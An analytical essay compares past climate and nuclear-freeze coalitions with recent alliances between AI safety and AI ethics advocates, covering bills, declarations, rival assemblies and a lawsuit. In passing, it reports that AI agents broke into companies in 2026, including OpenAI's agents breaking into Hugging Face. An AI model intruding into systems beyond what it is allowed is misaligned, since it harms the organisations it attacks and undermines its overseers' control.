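Hadden studied why some groups protested and others lobbied. She interviewed campaigners, spent hundreds of hours observing them, and searched news reports for cross-border climate actions in the European Union in 2008 and 2009. Groups with more ties in 2008 to organizations that had used protest were more likely to protest themselves in 2009. She largely ruled out the possibility that groups were simply copying protests they had seen in the media. *The power of peers* (Hadden and Jasny, 2017) similarly found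 that groups were more likely to adopt protest when the organizations around them did.

Groups may also choose partners who already share their preference for protest. Measuring the ties a year before the behavior reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Still, the result fits Hadden's account of networks, in which members get information from one another, share resources and learn which tactics their partners approve of.

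The two networks held rival actions at Copenhagen. *Networks in Contention* opens with one march in which a few people smashed windows and the police arrested more than 700. The remaining marchers chanted "climate justice now!" about half a mile from the other protesters. In response to the direct action, the summit's organizers severely restricted access for campaign groups in general during the final days.

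The summit did not produce the treaty that most campaigners wanted. Busby doubts that a united movement would have changed this, because the financial crisis and a new American administration had made a treaty unlikely months earlier. The split therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. The campaigners achieved little, although the justice network persuaded a few governments, including those of Bolivia and Venezuela, to adopt its language.

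Both climate networks wanted a strong agreement, but this did not hold them together. AI safety and AI ethics groups could likewise agree on binding standards and still divide over whether to help companies write them or to protest outside company offices. Hadden's results suggest that their tactics will diverge further if each group works only with its own allies. Friends of the Earth had ties to both climate networks but was unwilling or unable to mediate between them. An AI coalition would need at least one organization that both sides trust and that is willing to spend time mediating.

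### How the climate campaigners came back together

Many campaigners had called Copenhagen the last chance to save the planet, and its failure discouraged them. In *Narrating political opportunities*, De Moor and Wahlström (2019) studied how memories of this defeat affected plans for the 2015 summit in Paris. They attended strategy meetings and interviewed 31 people. One organizer said that the European climate movement had "completely collapsed" after Copenhagen and that mass campaigns had been impossible for years.

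Activists remembered the Warsaw summit of November 2013 as the moment they reunited. People who had argued about carbon markets could agree that the talks were going badly, and a broad coalition that included both CAN and Friends of the Earth International walked out to protest the presence of fossil fuel interests.

The People's Climate March in New York followed in September 2014. Hadden (2014), in *What's Next for the Global Climate Movement*, reported that more than 1,500 organizations supported it and an estimated 400,000 people took part. Union members carried signs calling climate change a labor issue, religious leaders rode on a wooden ark, and antiwar groups linked emissions to the military. She wrote that the idea of climate justice, which had divided organizations in 2009, had "unified the movement".

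She was writing within days of the march. The unity had limits. Few signs mentioned the UN meeting, the march's official target. Falzon and colleagues (2018) describe a separate action the next day, Flood Wall Street, for people who wanted to connect climate change to capitalism. Holding two events let the more radical groups make their argument without asking every union and church to endorse it.

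At the Paris climate summit, large organizations such as Greenpeace and WWF worked in one coalition with trade unions and indigenous groups, and this coalition cooperated with a smaller one of radical groups. De Moor (2018), in *The 'efficacy dilemma' of transnational climate activism*, finds a "historic degree of unification" around wanting to pay less attention to the official negotiations. Campaigners still disagreed about how far to ignore them. They planned a family-friendly march before the summit for people who hoped to influence it, and civil disobedience later for people who expected it to fail. Two weeks before the summit, terrorists killed 130 people in Paris and the government banned protests, but the campaigners adapted their plans and carried them out.

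The groups were closer to coexisting under a common theme than to agreeing on one demand. But they did coordinate their plans, partly because none of them had to give up a favorite tactic.

Copenhagen is also a warning to AI campaigners about deadlines. An AI safety group that expects a catastrophe soon may be tempted to call a bill on binding standards the last chance to prevent it. If the bill fails, supporters who believed this have little reason to come to the next meeting.

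### Comparing the two cases

The freeze campaign moved much faster than the climate networks. It held its great rally 26 months after Forsberg published her proposal, while the climate networks took almost six years to get from Bali to the walkout in Warsaw. The comparison is slightly unfair to the climate networks, because the peace groups Forsberg addressed had not split into rival networks first.

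Both coalitions were broad, but politicians learned different things from them. A vote for the freeze showed support for a particular policy. The climate march was one of 2,808 events in 166 countries, and people could attend any of them whether they supported carbon trading, opposed it, or had never heard of it. Governments could see that many people were worried, but not what would satisfy them.

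Governments did reach an agreement in Paris. Inside Story attributes much of the pressure for it to an informal alliance of campaign groups, businesses, academics and others that had worked out after Copenhagen what result would be acceptable. If that is right, a specific demand mattered here too, though it came from people working on the details rather than from everyone in the streets. We can't tell from either case how much the campaigners changed the outcome.

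The two movements suffered losses at different times. Peace activists gave up broader aims at the beginning and then saw politicians weaken what was left. Climate campaigners kept their different aims and tactics, but lost access at Copenhagen and several years afterward.

AI groups could try to combine the two approaches. A few organizations from each community would draft the clauses on audits and lobby for them, while a wider set of unions, churches and campaign groups supported the bill for their own reasons. The drafters would need the wider group's permission before trading a clause away.

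### Radicals outside, moderates inside

Radicals may help or harm the moderates on their side. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, which Busby describes as a contested idea. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable, so that a government negotiates with the moderates to avoid something worse, or they may provoke a crackdown that hurts everyone.

At Copenhagen, the harm the radicals did to moderate campaigners is easier to see than the help they gave. The organizers' restrictions affected groups that had come to lobby, and controls continued at later meetings. But moderates also took up the language of climate justice in later negotiations, and by 2014 Hadden thought this language had helped the movement grow. The radicals seem to have reduced the moderates' access in the short run and given them a better message in the long run, though one summit is too little evidence for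 a general rule.

The freeze campaign tried to avoid the problem by looking as respectable as possible, which probably helped it win endorsements from bishops and school administrators. Reagan still claimed that foreigners were manipulating the campaign, so moderates can't count on looking respectable to protect them from an opponent who feels threatened.

In AI, the outsiders include people who want to ban superintelligence and people who want to resist AI altogether. A senator might support binding standards because they look like a modest compromise next to a permanent ban. The same senator might refuse to meet anyone from the movement if protesters damaged a data center. Groups asking for standards can't control which of these happens, but before a bill reaches a vote, they can agree on how to respond if someone uses violence in their name and whether to keep working with groups that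 want a ban.

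## Whether joint campaigns on AI have brought in the researchers

Campaigns for AI rules have become much broader since the pause letter of March 2023. Unions, consumer groups, churches, bereaved parents and conservative broadcasters have joined AI safety groups in letters and public statements. The best-known AI ethics institutes have mostly stayed out of these alliances or organized their own, although a few people from that community have signed.

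### Two bills in California

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It dealt with disasters such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns on poverty and monopoly. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women.

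OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought it would burden universities and people who share models freely. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley Democrat, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones, such as misinformation and discrimination. AI ethics researchers had made a very similar criticism of the pause letter, but Lofgren was using it to try to stop a regulation.

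Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it singled out models for their cost and size, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

A month earlier, California's AB 2930, which did deal with such decisions, had failed without a final vote. It would have required companies to check automated decision tools for discrimination. Legislators had narrowed it to employment, but it might still have covered an AI hiring agent. Each community had therefore lost a bill within about a month. A joint campaign for both bills could have answered Lofgren's objection, but it would also have united their opponents.

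A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo audits.

### The Senate votes 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that dozens of different state laws would slow American companies in their race with China. His version withheld broadband money from states that kept regulating AI.

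The ban threatened laws on biased hiring and deepfakes as well as catastrophic risk. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, testified against it in the House. More than a hundred organizations signed a letter opposing it, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also campaigned against it, as did 40 state attorneys general from both parties.

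Cruz then offered a compromise to Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and musicians. Under it, the ban would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Blackburn accepted, heard from angry campaigners, and withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

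This is the best example so far of AI ethics and AI safety groups winning something on the same side, and they won despite concessions meant to win over some of the opposition. But they were defending existing laws, so they did not have to agree on what a new law should require. They also acted largely separately, through their own letters and testimony. Many senators cared about states' authority or broadband funding, and may have had no opinion on AI's dangers. The victory was also limited, because that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

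### A ban on superintelligence

That autumn, AI safety groups organized two international appeals. More than 200 prominent people signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which was presented in September 2025 as the United Nations General Assembly opened its high-level week. It lists concerns of both communities, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, but all three organizations behind it came from AI safety: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and Stuart Russell's center at Berkeley.

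In October the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. According to Hardin, the first signatories included Bengio and Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. No accident prompted the statement, though the institute released it with a poll showing that Americans didn't want superintelligence.

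The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to ban it without also banning useful systems. People who think superintelligence is imaginary had a different reason not to sign, since signing meant asking governments to prohibit something they believe no one can build. The statement didn't lead to a law, but its two conditions reappeared almost word for word in a longer text five months later.

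### The thirty-three principles

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came out of a January meeting in a New Orleans hotel. About 90 people attended, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which reprints the start of an article from The Verge. Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives, and nobody knew beforehand who else was coming. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), the agenda for the meeting, credits the institute with writing the preamble. Hardin, writing for the institute, describes several workshops on the principles before participants ratified them.

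Participants therefore had far more say than the Parrots authors did in 2023. But the organizers had chosen them mainly to cover a wide political range, from supporters of Bernie Sanders to supporters of Donald Trump.

By late 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. The organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, also signed, so AI ethics had some representation. Another signatory, Mustafa Suleyman, runs Microsoft's AI division and in November 2025 announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". His signature suggests that endorsing a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and popular doesn't commit signatories to very much.

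AI ethics researchers could support much of the Declaration. The signatories want developers and deployers to be liable for harm, people to control their personal data, and independent bodies to set safety standards. They oppose letting companies influence their own regulation. They also want it to be possible to find out why an AI system harmed someone and who is responsible, which would help a person whom an AI hiring agent had wrongly rejected.

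Yet none of the 33 principles mentions discrimination. The principle on liberty protects speech, religion and association but not equal treatment. The principles also omit policing, pollution from data centers and the working conditions of people who label data. The only reference to discriminatory outcomes is in a supplement by the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation. The institute endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles, said that people should not accept AI adoption as inevitable, and asked for stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights.

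The 33-point program leaves out discrimination, perhaps to keep conservatives' support or perhaps because nobody in New Orleans pressed to include it. AI ethics researchers would have had to sign a program that omitted their field's central subject.

The principles also differ in how much disagreement they would resolve. Requiring companies to test, before release, whether a chatbot increases suicidal thoughts is nearly specific enough to enact as law. "Trustworthiness", the principle that AI should be transparent, accountable and reliable, would leave all the disputed questions to be decided later.

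### The letter to the Senate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations sent a narrower letter to Senate leaders on September 16. They wanted government, not companies, to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI. They also asked for compulsory independent audits and for any federal law to let states go further. They called these demands the minimum and said that whistleblower protections and rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention.

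About a third of the organizations work mainly on AI safety. Others, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, work on consumer protection, open government or children's safety online. The conservative Institute for Family Studies also signed. All three sponsors of SB 1047 are among the signatories, so part of this alliance is at least two years old.

These groups signed a text stating that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". This is a striking statement for Consumer Reports, which is best known for testing cars and washing machines, to endorse. But its signature is uncertain evidence of what it believes, because an organization can sign a text just to support its demands. Moshe Vardi, for example, signed the 2023 letter even though he disagreed with nearly every line.

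Neither AI Now nor DAIR signed. The organizers may not have asked them, or the institutes may have refused, missed a deadline or preferred not to lobby. Unions and the large civil rights groups did not sign either. Five people signed as individuals. One is the New York legislator Alex Bores, and the other four come from AI safety research and forecasting, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

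AI Now would probably agree with much of what the letter asks for. It fought the federal ban on state laws in 2025. When governments prepared a voluntary pledge on AI for the COP31 climate summit, AI Now researcher Alli Finn objected that companies could not be trusted "to grade their own homework", according to the AI Now Institute. But its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, considers claims about extinction unsubstantiated, which would make the letter's sentence on existential risk hard to accept.

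None of the three demands depends on that sentence. AI agents had already broken into companies, which was reason enough to ask for independent audits. If the organizers had wanted ethics institutes to sign, they could have described the break-ins and let each group draw its own conclusions about extinction. They may have judged that senators would act only if they thought the danger was extreme, and that persuading them mattered more than gaining a few signatures.

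The signatories had warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Less than two weeks later, Trump and company executives signed voluntary standards at the White House.

### Two assemblies in five weeks

The day before the letter, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. A month later, AI Now held its own event in response, though it did not describe it that way.

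| | Pro-Human Assembly | People's AI Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Date and place | September 15, Washington | October 19, New York |
| Conveners | Future of Life Institute | AI Now and More Perfect Union, a pro-labor media organization |
| Speakers included | Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, clergy, Jacob Coxon | Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Lina Khan, Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein, Karen Hao |
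| Demands included | Human control of AI, protection of children, a "freeze" on AI | A wider moratorium on data centers, public control over how AI spreads |

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the Washington event as a sign that AI was upsetting normal politics. The speakers had different concerns. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over fears of superintelligence. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted politicians to give safety the same weight as innovation, and cited an agreement in which Microsoft promised not to train AI on students' data. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children, but told Curi that parents would not accept a good child-safety law in return for "a bad AI law". Cruz had offered Blackburn such a bargain in 2025.

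The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) is a hostile account by a Trotskyist party that opposes both Sanders and Bannon. It adds that the meeting was invitation-only, that C-SPAN carried it live, and that one speaker was Amy Kremer, whose earlier organization arranged the January 6, 2021, rally in Washington. In its view, Sanders had given the far right respectability.

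An AI ethics researcher could share that objection without disputing any of the Future of Life Institute's beliefs about AI. Someone who studies software used to track immigrants might refuse ever to appear with Bannon. Kremer's current group, Humans First, campaigns against data centers and also recruits on the left. At one of its events, Spitfire News found organizers from left-wing movements addressing a liberal audience while a former correspondent for Bannon's podcast sat at the back.

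In New York, the hosts invited writers and politicians who see AI as a question of economic power, and Coda Story headlined its article on the evening "Who will get to define the danger?" *Apocalypse Now and Then* (Roy, 2026), an essay the novelist published four days before the event, calls AI "capitalism's final destination". Khan had led the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust cases against large technology companies. *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Mamdani promised to press New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign a bill extending the data center moratorium she had already imposed by executive order.

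No speaker named in these accounts appeared at both assemblies, but Mamdani had already shown some sympathy for the other side's fears. On the day of the Washington event, Edwards (2026) reported in *Mayor Mamdani Joins AI Doom Squad* that Mamdani found the warnings about AI "incredibly alarming", though he was vague about what the city could do.

His own political organization was less receptive. In early October the New York City Council held a hearing on the dangers of AI and invited the heads of the big AI companies. *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide to testifying from the Tech Action Working Group of the local Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), told members that New Yorkers were already living with AI's harms and didn't need to imagine future ones. It suggested they talk about facial recognition, electricity bills and prices set through surveillance. Later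 that month, Capelouto (2026), in *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists*, wrote that the two sides agreed the industry was bad but disagreed about why.

The two assemblies resemble the rival climate networks before Copenhagen more than they resemble the nuclear freeze. AI Now has also built a coalition, with labor media, authors and a mayor, but it chose partners who share its account of the problem.

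### A lawsuit with borrowed evidence

On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

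The suit combines ideas from both communities. Timnit Gebru had accused the companies of trying to escape liability under existing laws, and these plaintiffs are using an existing law. They want a remedy close to the one AI safety campaigners have sought since 2023. By quoting the executives, the plaintiffs can also rely less on their own forecasts of catastrophe. An ethics researcher may still dislike a case built on statements that she considers advertising. The plaintiffs have not yet won anything, and a court may be reluctant to halt a whole industry's research under a consumer law.

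### Why the advocates came together

The simplest explanation for the breadth of the campaigns is a common opponent. Consumer groups, unions and AI safety groups all distrust large technology companies, and the attempt to cancel state laws gave them a reason to act in 2025. This is a better explanation than any change of belief, but it doesn't account for why AI Now, which has the same opponent, organized separately in 2026.

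The break-ins and resignations of 2026 probably explain the urgency of the later campaigns. The Senate signatories gave both as their reasons for writing. These events also seem to have moved some people on the left, such as Futrelle, who urged readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". But the Declaration appeared in March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incidents can't have started the alliance. They may have made it easier for consumer groups to accept the words "plausibly existential".

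Money is another possible explanation. The Future of Life Institute organized the superintelligence statement, the Declaration and the Washington assembly. According to the World Socialist Web Site, it received a single cryptocurrency gift worth about $665 million in 2021. The institute could afford to bring 90 people to New Orleans, and it has helped found a permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organizations. The coalition's steering committee includes Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, and the Omidyar Network, which is also one of the foundations behind Humanity AI. Without the institute, there might be far fewer joint campaigns to join. Still, Americans for Responsible Innovation published the Senate letter and Public Citizen went to court, so the alliance no longer depends on one organizer.

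Critics of the campaigns think the organizers are just looking for whatever alarms people. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but objects to groups that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. The critics are partly right. The Pro-Human AI Coalition lists messaging "proven to move people from concern to action" among its projects, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were signing up online content creators. But testing a message shows only that the campaigners want to persuade people, and the November midterm elections gave them another reason to do so.

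Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported in the spring that popular anger about AI was not working out as AI safety groups had hoped, after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centers. Unusually, the demand that had caught on was easier for AI Now's allies to support than for many safety researchers.

Advocates have united more than researchers have, though the difference is smaller than it looks from the lists of signatures. Researchers on the safety side, such as Bengio, Russell and Hinton, have signed repeatedly. Those missing are mainly on the ethics side, and joint papers between specialists in the two fields are also scarce. Signing is harder for a researcher who has spent years arguing that superintelligence is a fantasy than for a consumer group that can add its name and return to its other work, because colleagues and opponents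 will cite the signature against the researcher.

The organizers could find out how much of the gap comes from refusal by recording whom they invite, at what stage, and why people decline. If most ethics researchers never received a draft, earlier invitations might bring some of them in. If they read the drafts and objected to the same sentence each time, the organizers would know how much support they were losing by including it.
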